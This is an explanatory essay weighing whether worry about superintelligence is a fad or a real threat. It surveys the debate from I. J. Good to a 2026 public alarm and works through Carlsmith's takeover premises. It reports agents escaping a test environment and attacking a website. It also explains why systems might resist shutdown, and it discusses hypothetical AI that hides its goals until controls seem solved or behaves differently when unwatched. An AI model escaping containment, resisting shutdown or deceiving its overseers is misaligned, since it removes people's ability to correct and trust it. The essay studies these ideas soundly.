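# Is Concern About Superintelligence a Fad or a Genuine Threat? How to Tell

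## The dispute, and why a worry can be both fashionable and true

Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, from mathematics to strategy and persuasion. It would go beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that roughly matches people across such work. Some researchers and company heads expect superintelligence within a few years, and others doubt that it is coming at all. Some who expect it fear that it would lead to human extinction. Their critics regard that fear as a passing fashion among wealthy technologists.

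The worry starts from misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing goals that its makers did not intend. The system need not hate anyone. Engineers train a modern AI system on vast amounts of data and then look at what it does, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. In the Los Angeles Times' *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026), Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that warns against superintelligence, says that developers know what data they put in but have little ability to understand or control the system's goals.

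The argument also relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and fewer obstacles. This makes a wrong goal dangerous because, as a writer in New Humanist points out, human beings could be both resources and obstacles. In *Will AI Kill You?*, the journalist Jesse Singal gives the standard example of a "paperclip maximizer" that turns the whole universe into paperclips, including people, without bearing them any grudge. Engineers can find and correct a wrong goal in a weak system, but a system that can outthink them might hide the fault or resist the correction, which is why the argument concerns superintelligence in particular.

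In this debate, existential risk means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. A world in which people survive but no longer decide anything important would therefore count. People in the field often state their view as a p(doom), their personal probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. According to New Humanist, the computer scientist Yann LeCun puts his below the odds of an asteroid strike, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gives no percentage and says that everyone will die. Experts disagree so widely that a newcomer cannot settle the matter by asking one.

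### Sixty years of the worry

Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would at some stage take control, but the modern argument begins with the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one again. He called the result an "intelligence explosion", and the process is now usually called recursive self-improvement. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He also recognized the danger, writing that the machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Much of the later literature debates that condition.

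For decades few people took part in the dispute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew more people in with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which argued that a superintelligent system could outmanoeuvre humanity wherever their goals clashed, and might conceal its intentions until nobody could stop it. By 2015 Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates had all voiced concern. In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The company heads lent the statement weight but also gave sceptics an obvious question to raise, since their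 companies were building the technology.

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the most extreme version of the case in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book, whose title is also its thesis, became a bestseller, but this remained a specialist subject until the following autumn.

### The alarm of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 150 million views within three days, according to the Los Angeles Times. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10 per cent. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow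 down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk echoed him, according to Gulf News' *'I am the hoax buster'*, and share prices fell. The UN human rights chief called for urgent action, and the singer Sheryl Crow told her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously.

President Trump responded on 14 September with six posts on Truth Social. He grouped fear of an AI takeover with the Russia investigation and global warming, both of which he calls hoaxes, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The same day he called a technology conference in Los Angeles and told the audience that "the whole thing is a hoax". CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'* reported that he then asked for some care and prudence, but he did not concede that anyone should stop the industry. The Chinese government's response was also mixed. It dismissed the American executives' concerns as "fearmongering",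 according to the Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, while its minister of state security warned in print that AI endangered China's security.

Coxon's message was old, and a writer in Prospect finds it strange that it caused such a stir. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that people had tried to raise the alarm for years, but conditions were not right until the summer. That was when OpenAI's experimental agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem in mathematics. He also thinks that fear sells. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, quotes a colleague who adds public resentment of power-hungry data centres and anxiety about jobs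 as causes.

Only some of these causes are evidence about AI systems. An escape from a test environment is, and so is a mathematical result if it holds up. A voter's irritation about a data centre may make that voter readier to believe that a superintelligence would escape human control, but it is not evidence for that belief. The September alarm probably drew on both kinds of cause, and nobody has yet measured how much each contributed.

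The alarm had not faded by late November. On the 21st, a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers dating from 1859, with the help of the company's Claude model. Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, noted that the claim was still under scrutiny when Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, responded to it the next day. Superintelligence "is arriving", Wang wrote in a post quoted at length in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. In his view, models are now limited by specialised know-how, practical infrastructure and experiment rather than by intelligence. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improves itself without constraint. His post drew different criticisms in Common Dreams. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with the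 warning but pointed out that Wang had not offered to slow down Meta's own superintelligence laboratory. Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a physicist, denied that superintelligence was coming at all and said the danger lay in the people who control the technology.

### Four ways of calling it a fad

People who call the worry a fashion make several different accusations, and the accusations do not all fit together.

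The oldest charge is that concern about superintelligence is a religion for clever people. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski made it in a Zagreb talk, published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). He observes that the imagined machine is all-knowing and all-powerful, and will turn out to be either benevolent or the Devil. Believers feel great urgency, offer several routes to immortality, and need money. Intelligence doesn't protect them, he says, because people who can follow a long chain of abstract reasoning can follow it to a preposterous conclusion. Cegłowski asks his audience to imagine visitors in robes who make an unanswerable case that a UFO is on its way. Taking the inside view means weighing the visitors' arguments, while taking the outside view means noticing the robes. He takes both views of superintelligence, and objects to the argument itself separately from his remarks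 about the believers. The computer scientist Cal Newport made a newer version of the charge in 2026. As Singal reports it, Newport holds that AI leaders talk of apocalypse because Rationalists, the movement for clearer thinking that Yudkowsky founded, have always talked that way, and that their tone doesn't indicate they have evidence the public hasn't seen.

Much of the charge that this is a worry of the rich also comes from Cegłowski. He complains that his industry is full of wealthy men who think they are Batman and overlook the poverty around them in California. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru made a related complaint about the 2023 statement, saying that some of the people raising the alarm had themselves invested billions of dollars in AI companies.

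A more specific charge is that the warnings are marketing. Ghaffary (2026), in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, reports that critics suspect company leaders of making dire predictions to advertise the power of their products, to present themselves as the safest hands, or to obtain regulation that suits large firms. The writer in Prospect similarly argues that boosters and "doomers" differ less than they seem to, since both proclaim the technology's awesome power. The same article quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects that the news treats people inside the industry as the experts and everyone else as sceptics. Coxon evidently expected the marketing charge, since he wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt".

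Others describe a moral panic, a term the sociologist Stanley Cohen popularised in 1972 for public alarm out of proportion to its object. *Prospect*'s writer speaks of "the current panic", and Brad Gerstner, an investor, complained of "hyperbolic scare tactics" driven by a political agenda. Trump and his adviser David Sacks go further. Sacks blames a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that he and his fellow podcasters suggested the September alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season. Alleging a hoax is different from alleging a panic, because a panic can spread without anyone directing it.

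Unlike a religious convert, a marketer need not be sincere. Trump himself asked why AI companies would want rules that would bankrupt them, a question that is hard to reconcile with the theory that the warnings are good for business. A critic can reply that different people are guilty of different things. That is the most defensible version of the charge, but it means that evidence against one group does not count against the others. Even if all of them were guilty, that would not show what a superintelligence would do.

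### Attention and the world

A fad is a rise in attention that evidence does not explain and that fades without anyone solving or refuting the problem. A genuine threat is a harm that is large enough, and likely enough on the best evidence, to justify action. Concern about a genuine threat can still be a fad. People can take up a true belief because their friends hold it or a celebrity recommends it, and later drop it for equally poor reasons. In the early 1980s, fear of nuclear war drew large crowds to protest in Western capitals. Arms treaties partly explain why that fear subsided, but thousands of warheads remained after the protests ended.

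| | Well founded | Not well founded |
|---|---|---|
| **Fashionable** | Nuclear war, early 1980s: mass protest against weapons that stood ready for launch | Halley's Comet, 1910: a newspaper scare that gas in the comet's tail would poison life on Earth |
| **Not fashionable** | Childbed fever, 1847: Ignaz Semmelweis warned that doctors' unwashed hands were killing mothers, and most colleagues rejected the idea | Burning of the atmosphere, before the first atomic test in 1945: a few physicists raised the possibility and their calculations ruled it out |

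A question can be reasonable to ask even if the worry behind it turns out not to be well founded. Cegłowski, on Idle Words, calls the question about the atmosphere a legitimate concern, and adds that the physicists could trust their answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has comparable laws for the behaviour of a superintelligence, so no one can calculate whether the worry about it is well founded. In September 2026 that worry moved into the top row of the table, but this did not show which column it belongs in.

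Singal calls one common mistake "the weirdo argument," which holds that because many people in AI safety are odd, the public should discount their claims. This is a form of the genetic fallacy, the inference that a belief is false because of how people came to hold it. The history of a belief is still useful, because it affects how much the number of believers should count. In an information cascade, people copy earlier choices and ignore what they privately know, so a thousand believers provide little more evidence than the first few. Discovering a cascade therefore removes the belief's popularity as a reason to accept it, but does not give a reason to think the belief is false.

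A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If, to use invented figures, 60 in every 100 true warnings of catastrophe become fashionable at some point and 40 in every 100 false ones do, the ratio is 60 to 40, or 1.5. A reader who starts at a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe (odds of 1 to 9) multiplies those odds by 1.5 and gets 1 to 6, or about 14 per cent. If the two figures are swapped, the same reader drops to about 7 per cent. Fashion alone therefore moves the estimate by three or four percentage points, in a direction that depends on guessed figures.

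### The order of the tests

Eight tests do better, and they work best in a fixed order. The first is whether the claim is specific enough to check. The next three test the people involved, to show how far to rely on their word. The record of past alarms then gives a starting estimate, which expert forecasts and the behaviour of AI systems can raise or lower. The decision about how much attention the threat deserves comes last because it depends on the harm an error would do as well as on probabilities. A false alarm would do harm too, since the New Humanist article warns that frightened democracies reach for emergency powers and suspend freedoms.

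| Test | What it can settle | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| State the claim precisely | Whether the two sides disagree about the same thing, and what would count against each | Whether the claim is true |
| Weigh each speaker's interests | How much a speaker's word adds to the case | Whether the speaker is right; interested people sometimes tell the truth |
| Find out who worries | Whether the worry is confined to the rich or to the technology industry | Whether those who share it have good grounds |
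| Trace how the worry spread | Whether many believers represent many independent judgements | Whether the first believers were right |
| Compare past alarms | A base rate: how often disaster followed in a reference class, the set of past cases chosen for comparison | Whether superintelligence belongs with those cases |
| Read expert forecasts | What informed people expect, and how widely they differ | Who is right about an event with no precedent |
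| Check predictions against AI behaviour | Whose account of existing systems has held up | How a far more capable system would behave |
| Decide how much attention it deserves | What a given probability justifies, once the stakes and costs are clear | The probability itself |

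## State the claim so that it could turn out wrong

"AI could kill us all" is hard to test because almost nothing counts against it. "Could" covers both a one per cent chance and a near certainty, and the sentence leaves out both a date and the steps by which a computer program would kill anyone. Jacob Coxon's warning gave a date, the end of the decade. But the post, as Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* quotes it, described what AI developers believe, and that description may have been accurate even if everybody is alive in 2031. Evan Hubinger's estimate, a chance above 10 per cent within ten years, has a number and a deadline. Still, nobody would be alive to observe the outcome that would support it, and survival would be only weak evidence against it, since someone who puts the risk at 11 per cent expects people to survive 89 times in 100.

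The remedy is to split the claim into steps that people can check along the way. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is a good model. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out six premises, all with the same deadline of 2070, so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see them confirmed or falsified. The table shortens his wording and adds the names in the first column and the refutations in the last.

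| Premise | What has to be true by 2070 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy, engineering and persuasion. The systems carry out plans and understand what power over people would gain them | The best systems still fail at such tasks, or need people to plan for them |
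| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | Buyers prefer narrow tools, or governments make the powerful ones unprofitable |
| Difficulty | Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that look attractive to deploy | Engineers find a cheap method of keeping systems to their instructions, and it works in unfamiliar situations |
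| Power-seeking | Some deployed systems seek power because of faulty objectives, and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | Decades of wide use pass without damage on that scale from this cause |
| Takeover | Some of this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | Serious failures happen, and people contain every one |
| Catastrophe | The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | Humanity's long-term prospects turn out well under such systems |

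Each premise assumes that the ones above it hold. The capability premise requires less than superintelligence, because the systems Carlsmith describes need to beat the best humans only at some tasks that bring power. He needs the last premise because he defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A reader who counts a permanent loss of human control as a catastrophe in itself can leave that premise out.

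### Goals and power

The argument that a very capable machine could be harmful relies on two ideas. The first, which Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. This is a claim about what is possible, so it allows for brilliant systems with kind goals. It rules out only the idea that a system would acquire kind goals simply by becoming more intelligent.

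Some philosophers reject it because they think moral facts exist and a sufficiently rational being would discover and act on them. If they are right, the difficulty premise becomes much weaker, since the most capable systems would correct their own goals. Their opponents answer that a being can know what is right without caring about it, just as a con artist can understand honesty very well and still deceive people.

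The second idea is instrumental convergence, which explains why so many different goals would lead to the same dangerous behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system can end up in one of four situations. It ends up in the first if its owners switch it off now, and can choose among the other three if it keeps running. If its goal is picked at random, there is a three in four chance that the situation that best satisfies it is one the system can reach only by staying on. With a hundred situations, the chance is 99 per cent. The system would therefore usually have a reason to stay on, even if nobody programmed it to fear death. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) explains that, for almost any goal, a system can predict that it will achieve more if it continues to operate.

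Money, computers and influence work in the same way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, cites mathematical work by Alexander Turner and colleagues in which power-seeking tends to be the best policy for a wide range of objectives. It also describes an experiment in which simulated players played hide-and-seek. The hiders learned to seize movable blocks and lock them into barriers, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the barriers. The players didn't need to "want" blocks in a human sense to learn this.

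Both kinds of evidence have limits. The mathematics is about ideal decision-makers, but developers don't build those, and they don't pick goals at random. The hiders took control of some blocks in a game that rewarded hiding, which is very different from taking control of people. Instrumental convergence gives a good reason to expect pressure towards power-seeking, but researchers need experiments to find out how strong that pressure is in a system that engineers have trained to be obedient.

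### Six assumptions, and a dispute about self-improvement

Maciej Cegłowski's 2016 talk, published on Idle Words, gives a different list of what people worried about superintelligence have to assume. Minds exist, so thinking is physically possible. The brain is ordinary matter, which people could in principle copy. Many kinds of mind are possible, and no law of physics caps intelligence at the human level, just as none stopped motorcycles from going faster than cheetahs. Computers can still get much smaller and faster. An artificial mind would work at the pace of electronics, in microseconds, without a human upbringing. Finally, whatever its goals were, it would try to improve itself repeatedly.

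None of these has a date. Most readers will grant the first four but disagree about the last two. Cegłowski points out that a person cannot become a better neurosurgeon by finding the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery and operating on it. He says trained AI systems are similarly opaque, and that the only way to make such an adjustment is to retrain them on more data. MIRI replies that software differs from brains in this respect, because a program that finds a faster way to calculate can patch itself and restart, or copy its code into a successor.

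A computing veteran argues in Persuasion that there is nothing frightening about a computer that programs itself, since programs have helped to write programs since the first high-level languages, and that nearly every process of improvement in the real world eventually levels off. The second point is a fair objection to the idea of unlimited improvement. But the concern about superintelligence requires only that the limit be some way above human ability, and Cegłowski himself concedes that nobody knows whether the smartest possible mind is twice as smart as a person or sixty thousand times as smart.

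These objections weaken Carlsmith's argument less than Bostrom's. Carlsmith says he relies less than other writers on recursive self-improvement or a very sudden jump in ability, and he allows until 2070 for the systems he describes to be developed. But slow improvement would give people more time to notice and correct failures, which counts against the takeover premise.

### Whether intelligence is one thing

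Cegłowski makes a more basic objection, that the argument relies on "wooly definitions." General intelligence might mean human-like reasoning, skill with language, skill at designing AI, or an ability to predict the future, and an argument that switches between these meanings proves nothing. He also suspects that intelligence is not a quantity that can be increased indefinitely. For all anyone knows, a mind much cleverer than ours would be crippled by despair. MIRI accepts that the terms are vague but denies that the argument depends on switching between meanings. It argues that some problem-solving abilities must be very general, because whatever makes people better than mice at building submarines and particle accelerators cannot have evolved for that purpose.

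The dispute resumed in September 2026, when the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, saying that debates are a spectator sport, and offered arguments instead. His first argument, which Alexander quotes in his reply, is that people who worry about superintelligence treat intelligence as a "quantity of power" that rises from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. Pinker holds that any intelligent system is a mechanism, good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

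Alexander answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that his argument needs nothing subtler. He points to research in which a single general factor accounts for about 80 per cent of the variation in AI systems' benchmark scores, and to similar factors in rats, primates and birds. He also recalls a spoof paper, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines* (2017), which "proves" that no machine could be larger than a human because size has many dimensions. It may be unclear whether a short, fat man is bigger than a tall, thin one, but a cruise ship is bigger than both. Alexander accepts that present AI systems are better than people at some tasks and worse at others, but if the systems keep improving, he expects them to overtake people even at the tasks AI does worst.

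His argument about definitions is stronger. The benchmark result is weaker evidence because people wrote the benchmarks, and the *Persuasion* author reasonably objects that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. Pinker's point about experiments also holds. However general an AI system's intelligence is, a five-year drug trial takes five years. That affects how fast capability could grow, and perhaps how quickly a system could develop a new kind of weapon, but it doesn't rule out the capability premise by 2070.

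In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical letter to both men in the novelist's voice, Robbins (2026) phrases the complaint as "Smarter at what?" Anyone who uses the word superintelligence should be able to answer this. Carlsmith's list of tasks is one answer, and a reader can check his premise without settling what intelligence is.

### Whether a clever machine would be a powerful one

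Cegłowski argues that a machine on a server, without a body, might be as helpless with people as Stephen Hawking would have been if he had tried to talk his cat into a carrier. Having a body doesn't guarantee success either. In 1932, Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to cull emus, but the emus scattered and got away.

According to MIRI, a system can act in the world without a body if it has an internet connection. It can trade shares, rent computers, and hire people to do work that requires hands. People are also easier to persuade than cats, because they act on reasons and can be paid or blackmailed. As for the emus, repeated contests favour the side that learns. People once fought rats with clubs, for example, and now use poison and birth control. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without bodies, which supports the narrow point that a system can act from a server. The attack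 does not show that a system could hold power against organised opposition.

Cegłowski's best objection under this heading is that intelligence belongs to civilisations as much as to individuals. The castaways in the television comedy *Gilligan's Island* include a brilliant professor but cannot build a boat, and he argues that Intel's best chip designers would need centuries to make a chip on a desert island. MIRI replies that one machine can run many copies of a mind, and whatever one copy learns, the others can learn almost at once, so the right comparison is with villages of Einsteins. This answers the point about lone geniuses, but the villages would still depend on power stations and chip factories that people run, and they would have to win control of these or replace them.

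Some writers argue that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, and that people should expect smarter machines to have the same control over them. Carlsmith calls this argument suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never ruled them. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people will design AI systems.

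Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, give the fullest argument that intelligence will turn into power slowly, if at all. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. New AI methods may arrive quickly, but useful products take longer, and hospitals, banks and governments take longer still to adopt them. Meanwhile, people can keep control by the usual means of monitoring, auditing and limiting what a system may do. Narayanan and Kapoor also make a prediction that could turn out wrong: AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

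People who expect rapid self-improvement reply that slow adoption by hospitals does not slow down an AI company, which can use its newest system for AI research the day it is ready. They add that a system trying to escape control would not wait for customers to adopt it. Both replies assume that the company's own controls fail. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest against the takeover premise. If they are right about persuasion, which is on Carlsmith's list of abilities, their argument also weakens the capability premise.

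### Whether it would want the wrong things

Cegłowski doesn't believe in the orthogonality thesis. He says that complex minds probably have complex motives, and that a real paperclip maximizer would spend its time writing poems about paperclips. He also says that the smartest person he ever met, a former roommate, mostly lay around playing *World of Warcraft*.

MIRI offers a corporation as a counterexample, since it can pursue one simple goal, its own net value, through a complicated organisation. A system that ranks plans by the number of paperclips they produce will choose the factory over the poetry, however well somebody argues against it. MIRI concedes more on the roommate objection, agreeing that engineers may be able to build systems with limited ambitions. But someone has to work out how, and a company that gives up profit for an extra margin of safety may fall behind its competitors.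 The objection therefore becomes a research programme, and its success would refute the difficulty premise.

Pinker argues that the worriers confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. In an earlier piece, ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he says that the two just happened to come together in *Homo sapiens*. This is a good argument against any story in which a machine seizes power out of ambition, but it doesn't address instrumental convergence, in which a system seeks power because power is useful for something else. The *Persuasion* article's objection that machines will not spontaneously develop their own goals likewise doesn't address the worry that training will give a system slightly wrong goals without anyone noticing.

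Pinker also argues that a system which turned people into paperclips would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would invent such a thing and put it in charge. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that a machine that misread its instructions so badly would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with a large one. This argument rules out the literal-minded paperclip machine. It is weaker against a system that understands its instructions but has a different goal and behaves well until it has more power, because that system would succeed at the small jobs.

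Much therefore depends on how careful the people in charge are. Pinker has changed his mind about this. He admits that he did not foresee how recklessly AI companies would release their products, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on his September letter. He concludes that society needs sober safety engineering and independent oversight rather than talk of doom. But the admission also weakens his main reason for doubting that companies would deploy a flawed system, which was that a sophisticated society would never put one in charge.

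### Putting numbers on the premises

Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. Discussions of his work usually give the six figures, in the order of the table above, as:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

The premises about capability and incentives together give a probability of 52 per cent. Adding difficulty lowers it to 21 per cent, power-seeking to about 14, and takeover to just over 5. The last premise barely changes it. The result matches the total of about 5 per cent by 2070 that Carlsmith stated in April 2021. He called the estimate subjective and "highly-unstable", and nobody should treat it as a current forecast. It is useful because a reader can change one figure and see how the total changes.

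Suppose recent progress persuades a reader to raise capability from 0.65 to 0.95. The total rises to about 7.5 per cent, a modest change given how much of the public argument is about whether powerful AI is coming soon. A sceptic might instead keep Carlsmith's figure for capability but think that engineers will probably find reliable methods of control and that people would probably contain any failure. If she puts 0.1 on both difficulty and takeover, the total is about 0.3 per cent. She agrees with Carlsmith on four of the six premises, but her total is a sixteenth of his.

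In May 2022 Carlsmith reported that his estimate had risen above 10 per cent. Faster progress alone could not explain this, since raising the capability premise to 1 and leaving the other figures unchanged gives just under 8 per cent. He must have raised his probability for at least one of the other premises.

Pinker dismisses stated odds of doom as "moods with decimal points", a phrase Robbins quotes. This is a fair description of the individual figures, since nobody measured the 0.40 for difficulty, and 0.30 or 0.50 would be as easy to defend. The exercise still shows where two people disagree, and that evidence about control and containment would do the most to narrow the disagreement.

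### The trouble with long chains

Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes Pinker complaining that the worriers build their case by adding "one dubious assumption after another". Each further premise lowers the combined probability, which seems to support him. Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that this makes it too easy to get a small number, and calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. In a standard example from August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him an even chance at each, and arrived at about 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who had survived four stages was clearly stronger than Silver had supposed and deserved better than even odds at the fifth, so the stages were not separate coin tosses.

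The same could happen with AI. If systems had already done a trillion dollars' worth of damage despite everyone's precautions, that would suggest the precautions were poor and make a takeover look more likely than it does now. If we replace Carlsmith's figure of 0.4 for takeover with an invented 0.7, his total rises from 5 to 9 per cent. People also tend to choose middling numbers when they are unsure, and multiplying six middling numbers always gives a small one. Carlsmith's total was also not meant to be the whole risk, because it covers only one route to disaster and he says there are many other ways to worry about AI.

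Carlsmith anticipated part of this objection. He states each premise on the condition that the earlier ones have come true, and he added an appendix on the pitfalls of arguments with many steps. A reader can guard against the fallacy by imagining, before choosing each probability, that all the earlier steps have happened. A reader can also merge the premises into two or three, and if the answer changes much, the original numbers were not reliable. Dropping the premises would be worse, because a detailed story without numbers tends to seem more likely than it is. The objection is a sound warning about method, but it gives no reason to think that the true probability is high.

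### Signs of a badly stated claim

The easiest fault to spot is a missing date. Pinker (2026) notes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three without giving dates. By contrast, *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander wrote with colleagues in 2025, has a superintelligence release biological weapons in mid-2030. Alexander and his colleagues called 2027 their single most likely year, though their median estimates were later. A scenario this detailed is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, and readers will be able to say where. Alexandr Wang's announcement that superintelligence is arriving is much harder to check. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes him warning of a system "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field", but no unit exists for measuring a thousandfold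 difference in smartness.

Sceptics make the same mistake. The *Persuasion* author writes that "virtually all processes" reach a point where improvement stops, but no one can prove him wrong unless he says at what level of ability, or in what year, AI will stop improving.

Shifting definitions take longer to notice. Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* admits in a single sentence that superintelligence has no precise definition and says that we seem to be approaching it. *Consciousness Still Matters*, in The Hinternet, accuses Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of a "motte-and-bailey retreat", which means making a bold claim and falling back on a modest one when challenged. It says they began by predicting that AI systems would develop malign intentions and now insist that it doesn't matter whether the systems have intentions at all. The charge would be serious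 if their argument needed a conscious machine, but instrumental convergence does not need one. Carlsmith's premises mention only what systems do and how much damage results, and an argument that keeps to behaviour throughout is not open to this charge.

The worst fault is a claim that no observation could refute. In *AI 2027* the superintelligence bides its time until its makers appear to have solved the problem of controlling it. Such a machine is possible, and it would be hard to test. But someone who treats both good and bad behaviour as proof of danger has stopped learning from evidence. If a dangerous system and a safe one are equally likely to behave well in a test, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a good result should not change anyone's estimate of the danger. The worrier then has to describe a test in which the two would behave differently, such as one that records how a system acts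 when it has reason to think nobody is watching. The sceptic has to say in advance what result from that test would be alarming. Pinker told Alexander that he would rather see bets on verifiable predictions than an audience vote, and Carlsmith's premises provide several such predictions.

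## Weigh each speaker by what they stand to gain or lose

Checking Carlsmith's premises will take years, and few readers can inspect an AI company's unreleased systems in the meantime. They have to rely on people who can, most of whom have money, a reputation or a career at stake. Rejecting a claim just because the speaker has such a stake would be another case of the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he worked out benzene's ring shape after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. A dream is poor evidence about benzene, but other chemists tested the idea and it held up.

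The fallacy can be expensive. In 2005 Harry Markopolos, who had worked for a rival of the financier Bernard Madoff, sent American regulators a memo arguing that Madoff's fund was a fraud. Some officials who handled it distrusted him as a competitor hoping for a reward. But his argument didn't depend on his honesty. For example, anyone with market data could check his claim that Madoff's strategy would have needed more options contracts than existed. The fund collapsed three years later.

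Motives matter when a speaker offers testimony instead of an argument. If a researcher says she has seen an unreleased system and it frightened her, listeners can't check the system themselves, so they have to consider her honesty, competence and interests. Many speakers offer both testimony and argument. Carlsmith's employer funded work on AI safety, which doesn't affect whether his conclusion follows from his premises. But a reader may wonder whether it influenced the 0.40 probability he gave the difficulty premise, because that number is only his judgement. A speaker's record matters in the same way. OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 because it doubted his candour, which is a good reason to want a second source for his claims about OpenAI's systems, but not a reason to doubt I. J. Good's argument about self-improvement.

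Interests also affect which arguments people make. If a funder pays ten researchers to look for dangers and nobody to look for evidence against them, the ten papers may all be sound but together give a misleading picture of the risk.

### The robes at the door

If visitors in robes tell you about a UFO, taking Maciej Cegłowski's outside view means noticing the robes, however good the argument. On Idle Words, he supports this with Scott Alexander's idea of "epistemic learned helplessness". By Cegłowski's account, Alexander as a young man read alternative histories by cranks and believed them, then read the rebuttals and believed those too. Because the histories contradicted one another, he concluded that he was too easily persuaded to trust his own judgement. Cegłowski recognised himself in this. He used to drive home through Vermont listening to late-night radio about the paranormal, and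 sometimes pulled over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him.

This is a sensible rule for an amateur. If false histories convince him as often as true ones, his being convinced is no evidence that a history is true and should not change his mind. But the rule applies equally to Cegłowski's talk, which is also clever and persuasive. A listener who follows it would defer to the experts, who disagree about superintelligence. Alexander evidently doesn't apply the rule to AI, since he puts the chance of extinction at one in five or more.

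Someone taking the outside view would also have dismissed some true warnings. In 1939 Leo Szilard, a refugee physicist who lived in a hotel and had no regular job, urged his colleagues to keep their uranium research secret because it might lead to a bomb. Szilard later recalled that Enrico Fermi first answered "Nuts!" and then explained that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps ten per cent. Isidor Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Someone taking the outside view would also have dismissed Ignaz Semmelweis, who grew abusive towards the doctors who ignored him.

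If 99 in every 100 groups like the robed visitors are wrong, the outside view gives a reasonable starting estimate of 1 per cent that this group is right. It is a mistake to keep that estimate whatever evidence the visitors produce. The test is also unstable because it depends on who is speaking, and the speakers have changed much more than their argument has. A listener in 2016 would have seen bloggers and futurists, while a listener in 2026 would see the chief scientist of OpenAI.

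Cegłowski says that enthusiasts give each other more credit the more outlandish their ideas are. If he is right, strange ideas will gain acceptance among them whether or not they are true, so the enthusiasts' agreement is weaker evidence.

### The ancestors of the idea

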